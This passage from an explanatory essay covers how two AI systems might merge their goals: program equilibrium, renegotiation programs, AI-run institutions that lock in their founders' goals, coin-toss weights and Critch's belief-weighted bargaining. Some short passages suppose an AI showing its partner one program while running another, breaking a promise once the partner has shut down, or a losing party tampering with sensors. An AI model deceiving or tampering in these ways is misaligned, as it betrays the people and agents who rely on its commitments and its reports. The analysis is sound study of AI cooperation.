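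Some decision theories developed by AI researchers give A a further reason to keep its word. In a longer LessWrong discussion of the hitchhiker, an agent that follows timeless decision theory considers what would have happened if its way of deciding had led it to refuse to pay. The driver would have foreseen the refusal and left the agent in the desert, so refusing looks like a very bad choice even after the agent has reached the town. An agent that follows updateless decision theory works out in advance that the best policy is to pay, and does not revise that policy on arrival.

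These agents pay because the driver could predict what they would do. If B had handed over its resources without being able to predict A, A would have got the deal whether or not it was going to keep its promise, so it would have no such reason to keep it. So even under these theories, B has to be able to inspect A first.

### Making the promise part of a program

If B can inspect A, the two agents can write the promise into the program that A will run. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before choosing an action. In equilibrium, neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

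The simplest example is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2 under the payoffs used earlier. A player who switched to a program that always defects would face defection in return and get nothing. Cooperation is therefore stable even if they play only once, so neither player has to survive to punish the other for defecting.

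In an absorption, A could show B a program that spends 24% of the resources on B's goal once it has received them. B would transfer its resources only after checking that the program does this. A would have no decision left to make after B shut down, because the program would already determine how the resources are spent.

A can bind itself by letting B inspect its program only if that program will control the resources and can't later replace itself with another. A could show B one program and run a different one, or show B the real program but not a second system that can edit it. Editing isn't a problem in an ordinary program game, because the game ends once each program has chosen an action, but A's program would have to keep the promise for as long as the resources lasted.

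A and B could instead build a successor together, as Dai proposed, so that neither has to trust code the other wrote. The successor would have the compromise as its own goal, which would turn the absorption into a full fusion.

### Programs that renegotiate

Programs that can make binding promises might also bind their owners to bad ones. If two AIs each submitted a program that refuses to back down, neither would get a deal. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that can renegotiate such an outcome without exposing their owners to worse terms.

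In the Scheduling Game, for example, two people ask their AI assistants to arrange a meeting, and the people meet only if both assistants choose the same slot. The first number in each cell is person 1's payoff.

| | Assistant 2 picks slot 1 | Assistant 2 picks slot 2 | Assistant 2 picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Assistant 1 picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
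| Assistant 1 picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each person expects the other's program to give in to an opponent that never compromises, each person's best response is a program that always insists on its owner's favourite slot. Assistant 1 then picks slot 1, assistant 2 picks slot 2, and there is no meeting.

A renegotiation program keeps the stubborn program as its default but adds some steps:

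1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it runs its default.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs ran their defaults.
3. It looks up the outcome it would accept in place of that result. The replacement must leave neither person worse off.
4. If the other program would accept the same replacement, both carry it out. Otherwise, both act on their defaults.

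In the example, the defaults give each person a payoff of 0. If both programs would replace a failed meeting with slot 3, each person gets 1 instead.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player will prefer a renegotiation program if it is certain that the other won't punish it for using one, and if it chooses to renegotiate whenever it expects to do equally well either way. The program changes the outcome only when both sides have agreed on an improvement, so a stubborn negotiator who might worry about looking weak can use one and still bargain hard by default.

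The two programs might name different replacements, which would bring back the original disagreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program submit a list of replacements it would accept. If the lists overlap, the programs use a rule agreed in advance to choose the best outcome, or one of the best, from the overlap. Each list can also depend on the other program, so Assistant 1 could offer slot 3 to an opponent that would never accept slot 1, without offering it to one that would.

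With these lists, players who choose what they expect to be best for themselves will each get at least their Pareto meet minimum, which is the lowest payoff they could get from any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are meeting in slot 1 or slot 2. Each person gets 1 from the outcome that is worse for them, so each is guaranteed at least 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee can't generally be raised, because players may have beliefs that lead them to hold out for more than the minimum and fail to get it.

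The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The players can read each other's programs exactly and know each other's payoffs.
- They submit their programs at the same time.
- Adding outcomes to the agreed list never makes the rule pick something worse for either player, provided the new outcomes are at least as good for both as the old choice.
- Each player is certain that the other won't respond to a longer list by becoming less generous, and adds acceptable outcomes when doing so costs it nothing.

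The last assumption is the weakest. The researcher Lukas Finnveden has since pointed out that the argument for it is flawed because the other player might gain by shortening its own list in response. A program might fix this by adding the extra outcomes only if the other program does not punish it for doing so, but it is not yet clear whether this works.

The guarantee is worth very little to A and B. Any division of all the resources is efficient, including giving everything to A or everything to B, so the lowest efficient payoff for each is zero. The guarantee rules out a war that would be worse for either side than complete surrender, but B would end up with nothing in their fight anyway.

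Because nobody may end up worse off, these programs also can't take back a share that one side has already granted. If the default is to divide the resources 76:24, every other efficient division is worse for A or for B, so the programs keep that division and neither side can use them to get a larger share.

The same rule would prevent renegotiation programs from repairing a broken promise. If A's default is to keep everything, the payoffs are (1, 0), which is also efficient, and any improvement for B would leave A with less. Renegotiation programs can help A and B avoid a wasteful failure while both are still bargaining. Once B has shut down, A's program finds no other program at the first step and runs its default, so that default has to include B's 24% from the start.

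### Carrying out the wishes of absent founders

Even if A's program contains the promise when B shuts down, the program might drift away from it over the following thousand or million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) examined a larger version of this problem in *AGI and Lock-in*. They asked whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, would let people build institutions that keep pursuing their founders' goals after the founders are gone.

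Finnveden and colleagues think an institution run by AI systems could pursue its goals for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They argue that digital storage with error correction could preserve a detailed description of the goals for millions or even billions of years, and that copies kept in many places would survive local accidents. The institution would also not have to rely on human staff, who have ambitions of their own.

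The stored description would be of little use if the AI systems stopped caring about it. AI systems have to keep learning, and if they store their values as a tangle of habits and intuitions, as people seem to, new experiences might change those values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards:

- For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of an AI system with the original values and tell it only what it needs to know. It could brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the question.
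- It could regularly reset systems that do routine work to a version it has already tested.
- It could have many slightly different systems vote, so that random changes cancel out.
- It could keep its systems away from ideas that might change their values, even if that meant giving up some kinds of philosophy.

They conclude that an institution could more likely than not remove any internal source of drift that it wanted to remove. Whether this helps B depends on what A wants. If A values the 76:24 division, it could use these methods to protect it, but if A still has its old goal, it could use them to make sure that it never starts caring about B's. Leaving a fresh copy of B to judge A's decisions would also depend on A, which would have to start the copy, brief it honestly and obey it.

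Finnveden and colleagues argue that such institutions are feasible but say little about whether anyone will build one. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI system the goals its designers intend, although they expect that enough time and effort could solve this. They also allow that institutions free to pursue philosophy might all end up with similar values, wherever they started. In that case, A might eventually abandon the compromise for reasons that B would also have found convincing.

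Their strongest claims concern an institution with no serious rivals, which could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from interfering. A would be in much the same position after absorbing B. That would protect B's share from outsiders if A had truly adopted the compromise, but if A had not, nobody would be strong enough to make A honor it.

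## Can new information unsettle the compromise?

Two AIs have to agree on a merger before they know everything that will affect it. If the terms depend on a coin toss or the weather, both can sign gladly and one can still end up with almost nothing. The loser would then prefer different terms, even though neither AI broke a promise and neither's alternatives changed.

### Goals that cannot share

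Dai gives an example in which two rational AIs refuse to merge because their goals can't both be achieved. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its product, and 0 otherwise. Both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each.

Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a successor that adds their utilities with equal weights. If the successor has a 96% chance of reaching the paperclip target and a 95% chance of reaching the staple target, it will always pursue paperclips. The staple AI can work this out beforehand, so it refuses to merge. Different weights might make the successor choose staples, but then the paperclip AI would refuse.

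If the AIs are about equally strong, both would accept a 50% chance of getting their way. But under standard decision theory, an agent can't rate a gamble between two outcomes above both outcomes. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an agent that is irrational by the usual definition.

A lottery over the weights avoids this conclusion. The AIs hand over their resources and toss a coin that both trust, and the successor gives a weight of 1 to the winner's goal and 0 to the loser's. Before the toss, the paperclip AI has a 48% chance of success and the staple AI 47.5%. After the toss, the successor is an ordinary maximiser with one fixed goal. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) includes the same device in a model of two parties who build a machine together. The machine may choose between two policies at random before it acts, but then keeps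 to its choice.

The coin can be weighted. Suppose that in a war the paperclip AI would have a 45% chance of reaching its target and the staple AI a 35% chance, with a 20% chance that both are ruined. If war is the disagreement point and the successor is sure to reach whichever target it pursues, the Nash bargaining solution splits that 20% equally, which gives the paperclip AI a 55% chance of winning the toss.

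If the AIs tossed the coin before handing over their resources, the loser could keep what it had and fight.

Suppose the coin lands on paperclips, and a part with the staple goal has survived the merger. The staple part would like another toss, but that would cut the paperclip goal's chance of success from certainty to a half. The result is already on the Pareto frontier, so the parts will never agree to toss again. Only a threat could reopen the deal. If the staple part can halt all production, the new fallback is (0, 0), and bargaining again produces another even lottery. The loser of that lottery could force another if it had the same power, so no result would be final.

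### An agent that keeps tossing

After a full fusion, no losing agent is left to object, and the merged agent's own goal determines whether the result stands. If that goal gives paperclips a weight of 1 and staples a weight of 0, keeping the result scores 1 and a new toss scores 0.5, so the agent keeps the result and makes paperclips.

The builders might instead tell the agent to maximise the product of the two expected utilities, as in Nash's solution with a disagreement point of (0, 0). This looks like a good answer to Dai's puzzle, because the agent would then prefer a coin toss to either certain outcome. A fair toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while certain paperclips score 1 × 0 = 0.

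However, the same calculation applies after the coin has landed. Keeping the result scores 0 and a new toss scores 0.25, so the agent tosses again. If it repeats the calculation after every toss, it never makes any paperclips or staples.

Scott Garrabrant's *Geometric Rationality* (2022), a series of LessWrong posts, defends agents of this general kind. Geometric rationality is his name for a group of methods that tend to maximise the expected logarithm of something. Nash bargaining is one of them because it maximises a product, which is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms.

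Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob prefers Boston strongly enough that they would choose it. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California. Living there would suit him far better than either city, and would suit Alice about as well as Boston. The numbers in this table are made up to fit the story.

| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Product |
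|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

They have to plan for the case in which the offer doesn't come. If they plan to move to Atlanta in that case, Alice's expected utility is 2.2 and Bob's is 8.4, for a product of about 18.5. If they plan to move to Boston, Alice's is 2 and Bob's is 8.8, for a product of 17.6. The product is higher for Atlanta because Bob already has such a good chance of getting what he wants, so they plan on Atlanta.

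This breaks the independence axiom of standard decision theory. The axiom requires that if the couple prefer Boston to Atlanta, they still prefer Boston when both options come with the same 80% chance of California.

Critics argue that such preferences let other people exploit you. Once the offer has fallen through, somebody could charge the couple a penny to switch their plan from Atlanta to Boston. Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't pay, because they don't want to switch. They judge the plan as they did at the start, when California was still possible, and Bob accepts a worse outcome now in return for the good chance he had. This is the reasoning of updateless decision theory, under which the hitchhiker should also pay the driver. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that an agent can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable.

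An updateless agent would also stop tossing the coin. Judged before the first toss, the plan "toss once and obey" scores 0.25. The plan "toss again if paperclips win" gives paperclips a 25% chance and staples 75%, which scores only about 0.19. Tossing twice whatever happens also scores 0.25, but it wastes time.

### How far back should the agent look?

The defence works only if the agent keeps judging its plans from some earlier moment. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson, 2021) shows what can go wrong if it doesn't. The paper is about a moral view that gives extra weight to people with poor prospects, but its proof also applies to an agent that maximises the product of expected utilities.

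Suppose a survey will soon show whether a moon's ore is better for paperclips or for staples, with equal chances. The merged agent can then specialise in the better product or divide the ore evenly:

- If it specialises, the favoured goal gets a utility of 17 and the other gets 5. The product is 85.
- If it divides the ore, each goal gets 10. The product is 100.

After the survey, the agent divides the ore. But before the survey, each goal had an even chance of being the favoured one, so specialising was worth an expected 11 to each. The agent's choices have therefore left both goals with worse prospects than they could have had. An agent with equal linear weights avoids this mistake and specialises, because specialising gives a total of 22 and dividing gives 20.

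An agent that judged its plans from before the survey would also specialise. Gustafsson objects that this earlier moment is arbitrary, because we could always choose a still earlier one, which might favour a different plan. Using the first choice each decision-maker ever faced doesn't help if different people make the later choices, since each would then calculate from a different moment. Going back to the beginning of time raises the question of what anybody's prospects were before it was settled that they would exist.

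This objection is weaker for a merger, because the signing is an obvious date from which to calculate expected utilities. Both parties existed then, and both accepted the terms based on what they knew. The objection is harder to answer if the merged agent later merges with a third AI, C. Suppose the coin has already favoured paperclips, and the new agreement makes the agent calculate all expected utilities from the new signing date. The staple goal's expected utility is then 0 unless the agent tosses again, so the new agreement could undo the old result. To prevent this, A, B and C would have to write the old result into their deal.

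Bradley and Stefánsson (2025), in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, give another reason to abide by the result of the coin toss. They start from an example by the economist Peter Diamond, in which somebody has one good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie. Many people would toss a coin even if they didn't mind which of the two got it, but Harsanyi's theory ranks the coin toss equal to simply choosing one of them.

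On Bradley and Stefánsson's view, having a fair chance can be a benefit in itself. Whoever tosses a coin between two people gives both of them this benefit, and would take it away by ignoring the result. Tossing again after the first loser complains would mean that the complainer had a three-quarters chance all along and the other person only a quarter. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) is one of the works that raised the old question of why we shouldn't toss again.

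Bradley and Stefánsson defend these preferences against the charge that they must lead people to abandon their own plans. The charge has some basis. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, also found that inconsistent choices can arise when a fair process and a fair outcome do not coincide. But somebody who values the chances can predict that they will still want to follow the coin toss, because following it keeps the process fair.

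A merged agent's goal therefore has to count chances it gave in the past. The product formula doesn't count them if the agent reapplies it after every event. A and B could solve this by fixing the date from which the agent calculates, but drawing linear weights is simpler because the agent then doesn't need to remember the draw. They might prefer to draw weights of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 1 and 0. The agent would pursue the winner's goal almost as single-mindedly, but it would still have a reason to help the loser when this didn't harm the winner.

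### When the parties expect different things

Everyone agrees on the odds of a fair coin, but not on the odds of most other uncertain events. Dai found that such a difference in beliefs can also prevent a merger.

Two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Tomorrow they can try combinations at $1 each. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% confident in a different combination because they started with different assumptions (priors).

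If the two AIs stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. If they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, that agent gives each guess a 45% chance. A try is worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 to the merged agent, so it leaves the safe alone. Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

The merged agent's caution is reasonable, since at least one guess must be wrong. But each AI uses its own beliefs to decide whether to merge, and according to those beliefs, the merged agent passes up a very good opportunity.

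A different kind of successor could satisfy both AIs by keeping their beliefs separate and using each AI's beliefs to judge what is good for that AI. It would try both combinations, charge each guess to the goal of the AI that made it, and give the contents to the goal of the AI that guessed right. Both AIs would expect to do as well by merging as by staying apart, although one of them would be wrong.

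### Weights that follow the better forecaster

Critch proved that any efficient joint plan has to work in roughly this way. The theorem concerns plans that lie on the Pareto frontier when the parties make them, with each party judging by its own beliefs. A plan meets this condition exactly when, for some pair of starting weights, the agent always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂ × E₂[U₂]

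Here P₁ is the probability that party 1's original beliefs gave to the agent's observations so far, given the agent's actions. E₁[U₁] is the utility that party 1 would expect after updating its beliefs on those observations. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the same for party 2. Each party's effective weight is therefore its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to the observations. If the parties have the same beliefs, P₁ and P₂ are always equal and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

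Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and the agent is about to learn whether it will rain. A thinks the chance of rain is 0.9, and B thinks it is 0.2. If it rains, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Scaled to sum to 1, they are about 0.82 and 0.18. If it stays dry, the scaled weights are about 0.11 and 0.89.

Before the weather is known, A expects a weight of 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.11, or about 0.75. B expects 0.2 × 0.18 + 0.8 × 0.89, which is also about 0.75. The two expectations add up to about 1.5 because A and B disagree about the odds.

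With the square-root utilities from the earlier examples, the shift in resources is even larger than the shift in weights:

| | A's share of resources | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 95% | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| No rain | 2% | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| What each expects beforehand | | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Equal split whatever the weather | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both parties prefer this plan to an equal split, even though neither cares about rain, because the plan is a bet that each expects to win.

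An agent with fixed weights can't always imitate such a plan. In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights either halves the cake, giving each person 20, or gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour. Even if it chooses at random when options tie, at least one of the two always expects less than 27.

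The shifts also build up. If A and B each repeated their own forecast every day, without learning from the weather, each rainy day would multiply the ratio of A's weight to B's by 4.5. After three rainy days in a row, A's weight would be about 0.99. A party that assigned zero probability to something that then happened would lose all its weight at once.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built and ran a small agent of this type. It moved around a grid representing a frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would go as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice was slippery and would send the agent to the wrong square on a fifth of its moves.

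On ice that wasn't slippery, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move shifted weight towards the principal who had predicted success, and after eight of them the agent turned and went to goal 1. The principal who expected slippery ice gave eight successes in a row a probability of about 17%, so the ratio of the weights had moved roughly sixfold. On slippery ice, the first move went wrong. The weight of the principal who had thought this impossible dropped to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

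Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would have judged its prospects at each point on the agent's path, by running 100 simulations from that point using the loser's beliefs about the ice. On the ice that wasn't slippery, the loser would have thought it had a good chance until the agent turned, when its expected reward fell sharply. On the slippery ice, it would have known after one move that it had lost. The researchers point out that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. The experiment didn't test whether it would, because the principals were sets of beliefs and goals in a program and could not act.

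### Can the loser reopen the bet?

A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.82 after rain because A and B agreed beforehand on the weights for each kind of weather, and the agent is applying that agreement. This isn't a renegotiation, since nobody makes a new offer or a threat. The change also doesn't depend on anyone's ability to leave, unlike the shifts in weight that keep a party from quitting. If the agent went back to equal weights after rain, it would be breaking the deal.

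B can't get A to agree to reopen the deal, because A would lose by going back. They also can't improve on the plan by adding another bet. Critch notes that an efficient plan already includes every bet that both parties would want and the plan could settle. After a full fusion, the merged agent has no reason to undo the result, because applying the new weights is part of its own goal.

A surviving part with B's goal, however, judges its options by what it can get from here on. It now gets a utility of 0.22, while running 20% of the resources alone would be worth 0.45 to it, so it would leave if it could. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after the bets are settled, and they leave to future work the case of principals who keep some control over the agent.

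A and B could deal with this by limiting the size of the bet. Suppose either could leave with 20% of the resources. They could agree that the winner gets 80% and the loser 20%, so that the loser gains nothing by leaving. Before the weather is known, A would expect a utility of 0.85 and B would expect 0.80. Both are lower than with the unlimited bet but well above the 0.71 from an equal split.

B's part might also argue that the bet was unfair. The theorem assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already taken it into account. If only A had seen a weather report, B might have refused the bet had it known about the report. Critch suggests letting parties trade information before they fix the weights, perhaps with one giving up some weight in return for what the other knows.

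In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said he didn't regard the theorem as a recommendation. Letting people bet on their beliefs makes them more willing to cooperate, but those with worse information can lose one bet after another for as long as the system runs. He worried that somebody might apply the formula directly and leave people badly off under a plan that had looked good to everyone. He thought a good design would have to balance fairness against cooperation, but he didn't yet know how. At the time, the work had attracted scattered interest but no sustained follow-up.

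Filan also asked whether rational parties should disagree at all. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same prior can't disagree if their current opinions are common knowledge between them. Critch replied that people don't come close to meeting either condition. Two AIs might get closer, since they could copy all their data to each other before merging. That would remove disagreements caused by having seen different things, and the reason to bet on them. It might not help in Dai's safe example, where the AIs have seen the same safe and disagree because of their priors.

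In the rain example, the agent's sensor readings determine whether A's goal gets 95% of the resources or 2%. Even if this bet is fair, a surviving part that maintained the sensors would have a strong incentive to tamper with them, and a part that lost the bet could claim that someone else had already tampered with them.
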